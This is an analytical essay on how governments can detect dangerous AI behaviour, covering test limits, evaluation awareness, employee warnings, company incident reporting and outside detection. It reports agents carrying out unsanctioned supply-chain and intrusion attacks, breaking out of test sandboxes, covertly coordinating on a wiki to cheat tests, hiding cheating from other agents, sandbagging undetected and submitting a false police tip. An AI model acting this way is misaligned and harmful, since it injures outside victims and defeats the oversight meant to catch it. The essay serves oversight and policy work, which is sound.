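The same test may also have made the models look better than they are. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though still no login details. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it. But Help Net Security reports that the institute thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could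 improve the results. The institute calls its findings a minimum, which seems right for the models' general hacking ability but less certain for this network, because the models started with extra access.

A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a test range built around industrial equipment. UK AISI noted that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version of the model later completed the range.

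Classified knowledge is most useful for testing what a model knows about weapons. Testers without it can check whether a model repeats what is in textbooks, but they may not be able to tell whether it supplies a step that only weapons specialists know. When a test relies on classified knowledge, however, outsiders cannot check the questions or the scoring, and the government may not be able to tell the public, or even the developer, exactly what worried it.

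### UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

Realistic tests can be dangerous to run. In July 2026, during a routine hacking evaluation, agents run by UK AISI took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. The institute stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed 122 runs and found that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test in ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

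The institute wanted to find out whether GPT-6 Astra would do the same, without risking another real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the method. Testers asked the model only to complete a hacking evaluation. Other language models simulated everything it encountered, including the internet, so none of its actions reached a real system. The institute ran the test before Astra's public release and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity.

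Astra often attacked targets that were not part of the task. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, which faced fewer tests, completed none. Astra typically invented identities to submit its code to an outside software project. In some runs, it disputed security reviews that had correctly identified the problem.

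The institute then stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack. Clearer instructions evidently help a great deal, but 4 in 49 is about 8%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%.

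Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the reply. An operator who leaves an agent to work alone with a similar automated reply could get the same result.

The most useful finding for a government is that, under the institute's conditions, Astra completed these attacks nearly five times as often as its predecessor. That is good reason to require isolation and monitoring before anyone gives it hacking work. The testers chose scenarios to provoke the behaviour and removed a safeguard that customers' versions have, so the 29.2% figure does not estimate how often Astra would attack in ordinary use.

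The institute's main stated limitation is that Astra may have detected the simulation. If so, it might have attacked more freely because nothing was real, which would make the figure too high, or behaved better because someone might be watching, which would make it too low. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute thinks it possible that Astra could attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

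OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. The company reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may behave better across everyday coding and worse in a small group of hacking scenarios. An official who saw only the company's average would have missed the hacking problem, and one with only the British figure might have concluded that Astra was worse in general.

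### How much a clean result proves

GPT-5.5's zero illustrates a statistical problem that applies even when a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then

chance of n clean runs = (1 − p)^n

A tester who sees no misbehaviour can rule out high rates but not low ones:

| Clean runs in a row | Highest rate the tester cannot rule out, at 95% confidence | Incidents at that rate in a million real runs |
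|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Widely used agents may carry out far more runs than any tester can, so a government should consider the number of attempts when it reads "no failures observed." OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges in a September 9 revision that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

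### Evaluation awareness

The calculation above also assumes that test runs look like real ones to the model, an assumption that evaluation awareness undermines. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied evaluation awareness with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained models to reason, before acting, about rules against covert behaviour, such as hiding information from users. In OpenAI's o3, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs.

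However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this belief, models behaved covertly less often if they thought they were being tested than if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests. In one experimental training run, the rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A simplified case shows what this does to a score. Suppose a model misbehaves at a certain rate in real use and never when it recognises a test. Then

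measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of test runs recognised)

If the real rate is 10%, a model that recognises 20.6% of the tests lowers the measured rate only to 7.9%, and a tester would still see the problem. Recognising 95% of them lowers it to 0.5%, and recognising all of them lowers it to zero. In that last case, extra runs only repeat the misleading result. In practice the effect may be uneven, because the scenarios that testers most want to try, in which a model has an obvious chance to do something terrible, are probably also the easiest to recognise as tests.

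Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who its human operator was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity.

Testers have often checked for awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's safety overview of September 2026 reported that this check had become less dependable because Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform in evaluations, without being detected. The company stressed that these findings came largely from tests where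 it had asked the model to evade monitoring. They don't show how often Astra would sandbag undetected without being told to.

Figures such as the 20.6% count only awareness that models express in writing. If later models write down less of what influences them, these figures could fall even as awareness rises.

### How a false "safe" result comes to light

A model can produce a false "safe" result by hiding what it can do, but the cases above also include more ordinary causes, such as a time limit that is too short, an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, tests of an older version, or scenarios that omit the failure that matters. Testers can find several of these problems by repeating the test with a larger budget or a newer version, as happened with Mythos Preview.

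Other errors become visible only when someone reads what the model did, because a score shows whether an agent finished a task and can hide how. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score if the model gets the answer without using the skill being tested. In its review of the July incident, the institute scanned transcripts automatically and had experts analyse them manually. According to Dunton, the institute concluded that active monitoring during the tests would have exposed the behaviour sooner.

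Developers may also discover that their own test results were wrong. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model underperformed on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Astra may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since a model trained to avoid harmful requests might also do poor work on tasks that resemble them. Whatever the cause, a tester who took the weak work at face value would have underestimated the model. Evaluators placed inside a company might notice such underperformance earlier than a government that receives only the final scores.

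Real-world incidents have exposed other gaps. UK AISI built its Astra test around attacks that agents had already carried out, and found earlier incidents a valuable guide to what to look for. But it sees an urgent, unsolved problem in spotting kinds of failure that no previous model has shown. A government could therefore have excellent tests for known kinds of failure and still be unprepared for a new one.

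UK AISI used an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. In the game, one team prepares models that hide what they can do and another team tries to identify them. Because the right answers are already known, testers can measure how often a detection method works, which they cannot do with ordinary evaluations. In 2026 the institute also tested the monitors that developers use internally. OpenAI wants methods of checking alignment that do not depend on a model's written reasoning.

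Testers can avoid claiming more than they found by reporting specific results. "GPT-5.6 Sol solved Zero Energy in none of its attempts, with cyber safeguards off" gives an official the version, the task and the conditions, all of which are missing from "GPT-5.6 Sol is safe". Adding the number of attempts and the token budget would make the statement more useful. Negative results also need an expiry date. After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

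## Finding out what the developer knows

Outside testers observe a model for days or weeks, mostly on tasks they have chosen. A developer's employees watch it through training, read its logs and often use it for months before anyone else can. Employees usually see the first warning signs, so to learn of a threat early, a government needs a way to hear from them, even when the company would rather keep quiet.

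### What only employees see

The difference is largest during internal deployment and training. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published six reports of models acting in ways it had not intended, several involving models it had not released. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one unreleased model that edited the summaries it used to continue a long task so that it could "disregard its normal constraints". OpenAI found 27 altered summaries, which no customer could have noticed because the model was unreleased. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, the model told the agent reading one of the summaries to hide its cheating and said that it did not answer to corporations or governments.

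Employees may also know less about the research as AI does more of it. In Wasil and colleagues' research scenario, fewer and fewer scientists understand the experiments, and those who still approve the system's suggestions have no time to check them. The system also helps its allies on the staff argue against colleagues who want stronger safeguards. If a government began interviewing employees at that stage, they would know less than they had a few months before, and the system might have won some of them over. The scenario is invented, but it is a good reason to begin the interviews early.

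### Why a warning may stay inside

On September 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. In emails viewed by the newspaper, the employees said they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the article as it appeared in DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

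OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged it needed to move faster, and said it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. He did not dispute the emails in the remarks the newspaper printed.

The emails are good evidence that a warning reached executives and that the release schedule counted against acting on it. They are weaker evidence about the company as a whole, because the main account comes from a few unnamed employees and a newspaper suing OpenAI over copyright. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, either. But *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their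 test environments.

Outsiders who reported security flaws described a similar reception. Researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a bug that exposed users' chat logs, but its report languished until one of the researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. If warnings get attention only through personal contacts, a junior employee's warning may be ignored.

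Outside ratings are unlikely to reveal problems of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 rated OpenAI among its top three companies, though it gave no developer better than a C+. The institute works mainly from public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so it would not normally see how executives answer a worried employee.

Competition puts pressure on cautious companies too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, criticised this kind of reasoning in September, objecting to companies that say "we will only be responsible if other companies are responsible".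 Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports the remark without naming the companies.

Anthropic's old pledge to stop work if its safeguards were inadequate would have given governments a useful signal. Officials would probably have noticed a pause even if nobody had explained it to them. The new policy relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps, so officials have to read these and judge whether they are complete.

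Employees take a personal risk if they speak up. In a 2024 appeal called Right to Warn, former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. Some feared retaliation. Others may stay quiet out of loyalty or because they believe their own company is safer than its rivals. Executives also have financial and legal reasons to say nothing, since an admission can alarm investors before a share sale or help a victim sue.

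Companies sometimes keep an event quiet because of how they classify it. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki, and used it to trade tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI had set them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the activity for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI said that its legal team had not discouraged an investigation, but the denial quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* does not address what executives told their staff.

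OpenAI gave a different reason for its silence. In a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, largely as a research question. It considered the wiki similar to cases it had already described in research publications. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and says it told the public the next day, although Fortune reports that Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

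Google, by contrast, confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test, but said it did not regard the episode as misalignment. Officials would have missed the wiki if they had asked OpenAI only about security incidents, and the break-ins if they had asked Google only about misalignment. It is safer to ask whether any agent has entered, changed or written to a system outside the company without permission, however the company classifies the incident.

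### Interviewing staff

Wasil and colleagues propose that a government agency regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers. Interviewers would ask which capabilities staff find most impressive or most worrying, how much AI is speeding up research, and what they think of the company's safety plans and culture. American regulators conduct similar interviews in nuclear power and aviation. Interviews can reveal disagreements and discoveries made outside formal tests that a company's written report might omit. Employees also don't have to take the risk of approaching the government first.

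The main weakness is that only a few people may know about a problem. If m people in a group of N know, and officials interview k members of the group at random, then

chance of interviewing at least one who knows = 1 − C(N − m, k) ÷ C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. With five people who know and 20 interviews, the chance is 19% in a research staff of 500. If all five belong to a safety team of 50, and officials interview only that team, the chance rises to 93%. Officials would need just over 200 interviews across the whole staff to do as well, so finding out who monitors the models is worth more than adding interviews at random.

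An interviewee who knows about the problem may not mention it. If those among the five who know would mention it only half the time, the 93% falls to 68%. Officials can make disclosure more likely by choosing the interviewees themselves, speaking to them without managers or company lawyers present, and asking about specific events. "Has a model recently got around a restriction?" is harder to answer vaguely than "Is the safety culture good?"

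When interviews fail, officials may hear only that everything is fine. They can recognize the failure once the company discloses an incident and the date it was discovered. Financial Express lists discovery dates of May 25, July 9 and August 9 for cases that OpenAI published in September. An agency that had interviewed OpenAI's staff every month could have compared those dates with its notes to see which interviews missed which cases, then changed whom it spoke to.

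### Whistleblowing

Whistleblowers can provide documents and report what their managers want to hide. Wasil and colleagues suggest a hotline, either new or part of an existing service, whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. The FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the cybersecurity agency CISA already run lines for other kinds of reports. In the research scenario, worried employees do not know whom to contact. A hotline could solve that problem fairly cheaply, but it would not remove their fear of losing their jobs or breaking their contracts.

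Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some employees at developers of the most powerful AI models from retaliation. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the developer has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

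The protection is narrow in two ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem may have to rely on more general employment law. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who had seen agents editing an old German wiki would have struggled to argue that it met this definition, although a government would want to hear about that kind of early sign.

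In the European Union, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report infringements of the Act, but employees still have to judge whether what they saw might be one. Right to Warn made the same complaint about American law, arguing that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry AI employees are not yet regulated. Congress has not fixed this so far, and in September 2026 Mondaq reported that nearly all the AI bills introduced in the current session had stalled.

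A hotline may receive few reports because nothing is wrong or because nobody trusts it. One sign of distrust is that employees take their evidence to journalists, as OpenAI's staff did with the monitoring emails and the wiki. An official who relied on the press would have learned of the emails 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. Anonymous surveys, in which staff say whether they know of the hotline and would use it, could reveal the problem sooner.

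### Company reports

A developer can give a fuller account than any single employee because it has the logs, the model versions and the instructions its agents received. An outside victim may have almost none of these. Stone (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that this imbalance lets companies shape the response and obscure their own liability, and that disclosure should therefore be a legal duty.

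After the Hugging Face attack, U.S. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. According to Nolan, Ryan said the company refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report on the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the EU code's deadlines do not clearly cover this kind of event.

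OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 had already set out a general procedure for detecting critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. The company acknowledged the wiki only on September 5, after Reuters had exposed it, and promised to publish a specific framework for misalignment within weeks. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* 11 days later.

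Any OpenAI employee can now flag unexpected model behaviour to the company's safety and alignment teams, which investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and consider whether to publish the case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It sets no fixed timetable for complex cases.

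The missing timetable matters most in an emergency. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the track that has no timetable. A complex investigation can take months, but a government can start protecting people before it is finished. A short first notice with the known facts, followed by a full report, would serve the government better.

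The framework is still an improvement. OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and it now intends to publish cases before fully fixing the behaviour. Before the end of September, it reported that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. Nobody outside the company appears to have forced it to publish that case. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the US government and wants to develop more objective criteria with other companies and regulators.

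For now, OpenAI decides which cases to make public. It said its first six reports were not a full account of known cases and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. A run of reports may therefore mean that the models are behaving worse or that the company is being more open, and officials cannot tell which from the number of reports alone. Officials could learn more by asking how many cases employees flagged, how many the company published and why it withheld the rest.

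Outsiders can also reveal that a company's reporting is failing. NDTV notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package distributor RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. In late September an independent report on the Hugging Face attack described further behaviour by the agents, including attempts to message Anthropic's Claude. If outsiders keep finding problems first, officials should treat the company's other reports as incomplete.

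### How long disclosure has taken

Other developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, while the testing firm Irregular was evaluating its hacking skills. According to Mondaq's summary of the New York Times' reporting, the test's fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the testers had accidentally left the model with open internet access. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and took login details from a public repository in the other two. Google said that the model stopped each time it recognised that it had reached a real company, and that all three companies were notified.

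Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic published this account and later reports of other incidents itself, but the account came three to four months after the earliest breaches.

| Event | First act | Developer noticed | Public learned | Delay |
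|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | May 25, 2026 | September 16 | About 11 months |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | April 2026 | – | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
| Google model breaches three companies | May 2026 | – | September 18 | 3½ to 4½ months |
| OpenAI agents take over the German wiki | Mid-May 2026 | Weeks before disclosure | September 4 | About 3½ months |

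A better reporting rule shortens only the wait after the developer discovers an incident, and discovery itself can take months. The Indian Express dates the upload to October 2025, and Financial Express gives the discovery date of what appears to be the same case. Together, the dates suggest that OpenAI took about seven months to notice and another 114 days to publish. The other two discovery dates in Financial Express imply waits of 69 and 38 days between discovery and publication. Even the shortest wait is more than twice the 12 business days that OpenAI now allows for a minor investigation. In the breach of an Australian Medicare portal, OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 30 to tell the government.

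Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled a broader record of 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Only about 14 of the disclosures (24%) fully explained the root cause, and about seven (12%) gave the exact model and version. Without the version, a government cannot be sure it is testing the same system or warning the right users.

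Manifold sells protection against this kind of incident, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its record contains only incidents that somebody made public by October 30, so the median probably makes disclosure look faster than it is. The record leaves out incidents that were never disclosed, and it could include one from September only if the company disclosed it within two months. However, these figures measure the delay before the public was told, and a company may have privately told the victim or a government earlier.

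The Google case suggests that contractors are another source of information. Mondaq reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar break-outs linked to Irregular, and concludes that the recurring fault lay in the shared testing process. A contractor that works for several developers may notice a pattern before any of them does, so officials who interview developers' staff should interview contractors too.

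### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

The American nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at power plants. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI companies whose systems could affect national security. Government auditors would have privileged access to security information, attend meetings and regularly interview staff. Because they would be present when decisions were made, they might see executives reject a request for more monitoring, a refusal that is unlikely to appear in a report written months later.

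A resident inspector would need access to the developer's monitoring systems, a list of every model in internal use and the skill to interpret both, because training may run on computers elsewhere and a large group of AI agents can produce more text than anyone could read. An inspector who spends years among the same colleagues may also start to share their assumptions, which is a reason to rotate inspectors between companies.

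Inspection has most clearly failed when the inspector learns of an incident from the news. Officials can look for trouble earlier by comparing the inspector's list of models with the company's computing records, or by checking how many of the cases that employees flagged reached the inspector. An inspector who has never asked for an unscheduled meeting or raised an objection might be at a very safe company, or might be seeing very little.

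The voluntary version places private evaluators inside the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this as one of three steps for pacing AI development and committed Anthropic to it. Altman responded by pledging that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Even when evaluators have this kind of access, others may not learn what they find. Anthropic removed much of METR's best evidence before publication, so METR's staff knew more than they could show outsiders.

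A government that depends on private evaluators needs to know whether they may pass on what they see. It can ask each company who the evaluators are, when they started, which systems they can inspect, and who controls what they publish. It should also ask whether they can contact officials about an urgent danger without the company's permission. If they cannot, a warning may not reach the government until the executives who rejected it approve its release.

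## Noticing a threat from outside the developer

An AI agent that acts on the internet leaves traces on computers its developer does not control. Website owners, customers and independent researchers can find those traces and report them without the developer's permission. Outsiders uncovered several cases this way in 2026, but often months afterwards, and they could not always tell whose agents were responsible.

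### How wide release affects detection

Once a company releases a model, users can see what it does with their files and accounts, researchers can test it, and victims can complain. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which an AI assistant carried out after its owner asked it to book a sold-out fitness class. The owner knew what he had asked for, so someone outside the developer could connect the hack to the request.

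Few people can see how a model in internal deployment behaves. An internal-only research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and only a small number of the company's staff used it.

Wide release has a drawback, which a simple calculation brings out:

genuine reports = users × share who meet the dangerous behaviour × share of those who report it

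false alarms = users × share who report something harmless

Suppose a system has 500 million users, one in a million encounters the dangerous behaviour, and one in a hundred of those people reports it. Officials receive five genuine reports. If one user in 10,000 reports something harmless, officials also receive 50,000 false alarms. With 500,000 users and the same rates, they would receive only 50 false alarms but probably no genuine report. A larger user base makes a genuine report more likely, but it also gives officials far more to read before they find it. They can improve their chances by looking for several people who describe the same odd behaviour, since five matching reports are easier to spot than one.

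Developers have the same difficulty with their own records. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the scan missed a separate batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January. The search that eventually covered all four break-ins spanned 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000 would have produced about 48,000 false alarms in that search.

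### The Hugging Face attack, day by day

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 traces the behaviour behind the attack to May. The company had let its agents use Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, so they could install them without contacting the internet directly. On May 12 an agent that could not obtain a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents soon found such notes and wrote their own, which turned the service into a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the message board and the forbidden access.

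On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later Artifactory crashed under the agents' heavy use. Investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. The incident response leaders still did not realise that the agents had built a message board. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

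The agents then looked for test answers on Hugging Face. They found login details that its users had accidentally made public, and used these and flaws in the company's systems to run their own code on 41 of the units that process its datasets. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first unit, they had administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

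| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a government could have seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet; an OpenAI team noticed | Stray public traces, such as a page agents created on Hugging Face |
| June 27 | OpenAI traced an alert to a hacking test and let the test continue | Nothing |
| July 5–6 | OpenAI found that agents controlled Artifactory and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw | A software flaw, if JFrog had passed the news on |
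| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Public datasets that held the agents' commands and stolen files |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | A break-in with no confirmed culprit |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI followed up a new alert and connected its agents to the attack | Nothing new, unless one of the companies called |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its role | The developer's name and a first account |

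Some of the evidence was public during the attack. An agent had installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands every five seconds from a dataset anyone could open. Each machine made 17,280 requests a day this way, but they probably looked ordinary because programs download datasets from Hugging Face all the time. An analyst could have read the commands but had no reason to look for them.

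The intruder was also somewhat careful, so an alarm set to detect damage might not have gone off. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

Officials got their first clear sign of the threat on July 16, when Hugging Face announced the break-in, five days after the agents first ran commands on its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to its agents came on July 19, when agents attacked OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, so its monitoring had detected a separate incident.

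While investigating that alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder it was investigating had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible for the intrusion. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it, but an official who had asked for such details on July 16 might have had a lead to OpenAI before OpenAI did.

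OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet 46 days before the attack began and had traced an alert to the hacking test 14 days before it began. A government that relied on outside evidence would have learned of the break-in three days after it ended. It could then have helped Hugging Face recover and looked for other victims, but it would have been too late to prevent the attack.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI, and outsiders have checked only some of them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, while the web version of their report gives the dates as June 26 to July 13. Neither period covers May, when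 the first signs appeared. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Government bodies that found out late

On June 17, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes civil rights data about schools. One request contained a basic SQL injection, an attempt to pass a command to the database through a field meant for ordinary input. The attempt failed. Cable, Chiu and colleagues, working for Transluce, found the evidence in the records of Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that the agents had used to send requests (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026).

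The agents' task seems to have been harmless. The data they requested matches a question in a Google test of web research, about which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to reported victims of racial harassment. An official watching for agents with dangerous instructions would have had no reason to worry about these.

Transluce told the department about the attempt on September 25, 100 days after it happened. A spokesperson said the department had seen no impact on its services. That is reassuring about the damage, but it leaves open whether anyone noticed the 200,000 requests at the time.

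OpenAI confirmed two other federal cases that day. One agent found login details online and used them to get data from the Census Bureau. Other agents collected information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted some of it elsewhere. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that the company found no sign that agents had changed SEC systems or seen non-public information. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, confirmed that the data was public. The activity took place over the summer, and OpenAI told the agencies in the weeks before it confirmed the cases.

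These cases are less serious than the headlines about rogue agents suggest. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* rightly separates copying public information from using someone else's login and from attempting a hack. The cases are still worrying as a test of detection, because the same agencies might have been just as slow to notice an agent seeking secret information, though they presumably guard secret systems more closely than public web pages. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a more serious warning because an agent got into a government system.

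The false murder tip sent to Philadelphia police shows how a government can hold the evidence without recognising it. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted the tip through a form on the department's unsolved-murders website at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. The model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, according to the text quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page had not described a suspect.

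Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but didn't specifically cover forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought the model was probably making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

The police and Anthropic agree that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7, after 81 days. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes a statement in which the department called the delay "unacceptable". The police site's spam filter prevented harm, but it also left the tip among ordinary junk, where nobody had reason to ask who had written it. A more convincing tip might have wasted a detective's time, and the police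 would still not have known that it came from an AI system.

The public cannot examine similar incidents at other agencies. In October Anthropic reported that its models had submitted a real government form by mistake and got around a state agency's fee for data. It withheld most of the organisations' names at their request, to protect their systems. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents independent researchers from checking whether the company found every incident.

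### Ways to look for agents, and what they miss

Server logs are the most direct evidence, because every website can record each request and the address it came from. But when a request passes through another service, the log shows only that service's address. When the agents sent requests through Arquivo.pt, the Department of Education's logs would presumably have shown a Portuguese archive as the visitor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face similarly relayed requests through a screenshot service, a web-testing tool and another company's cloud application.

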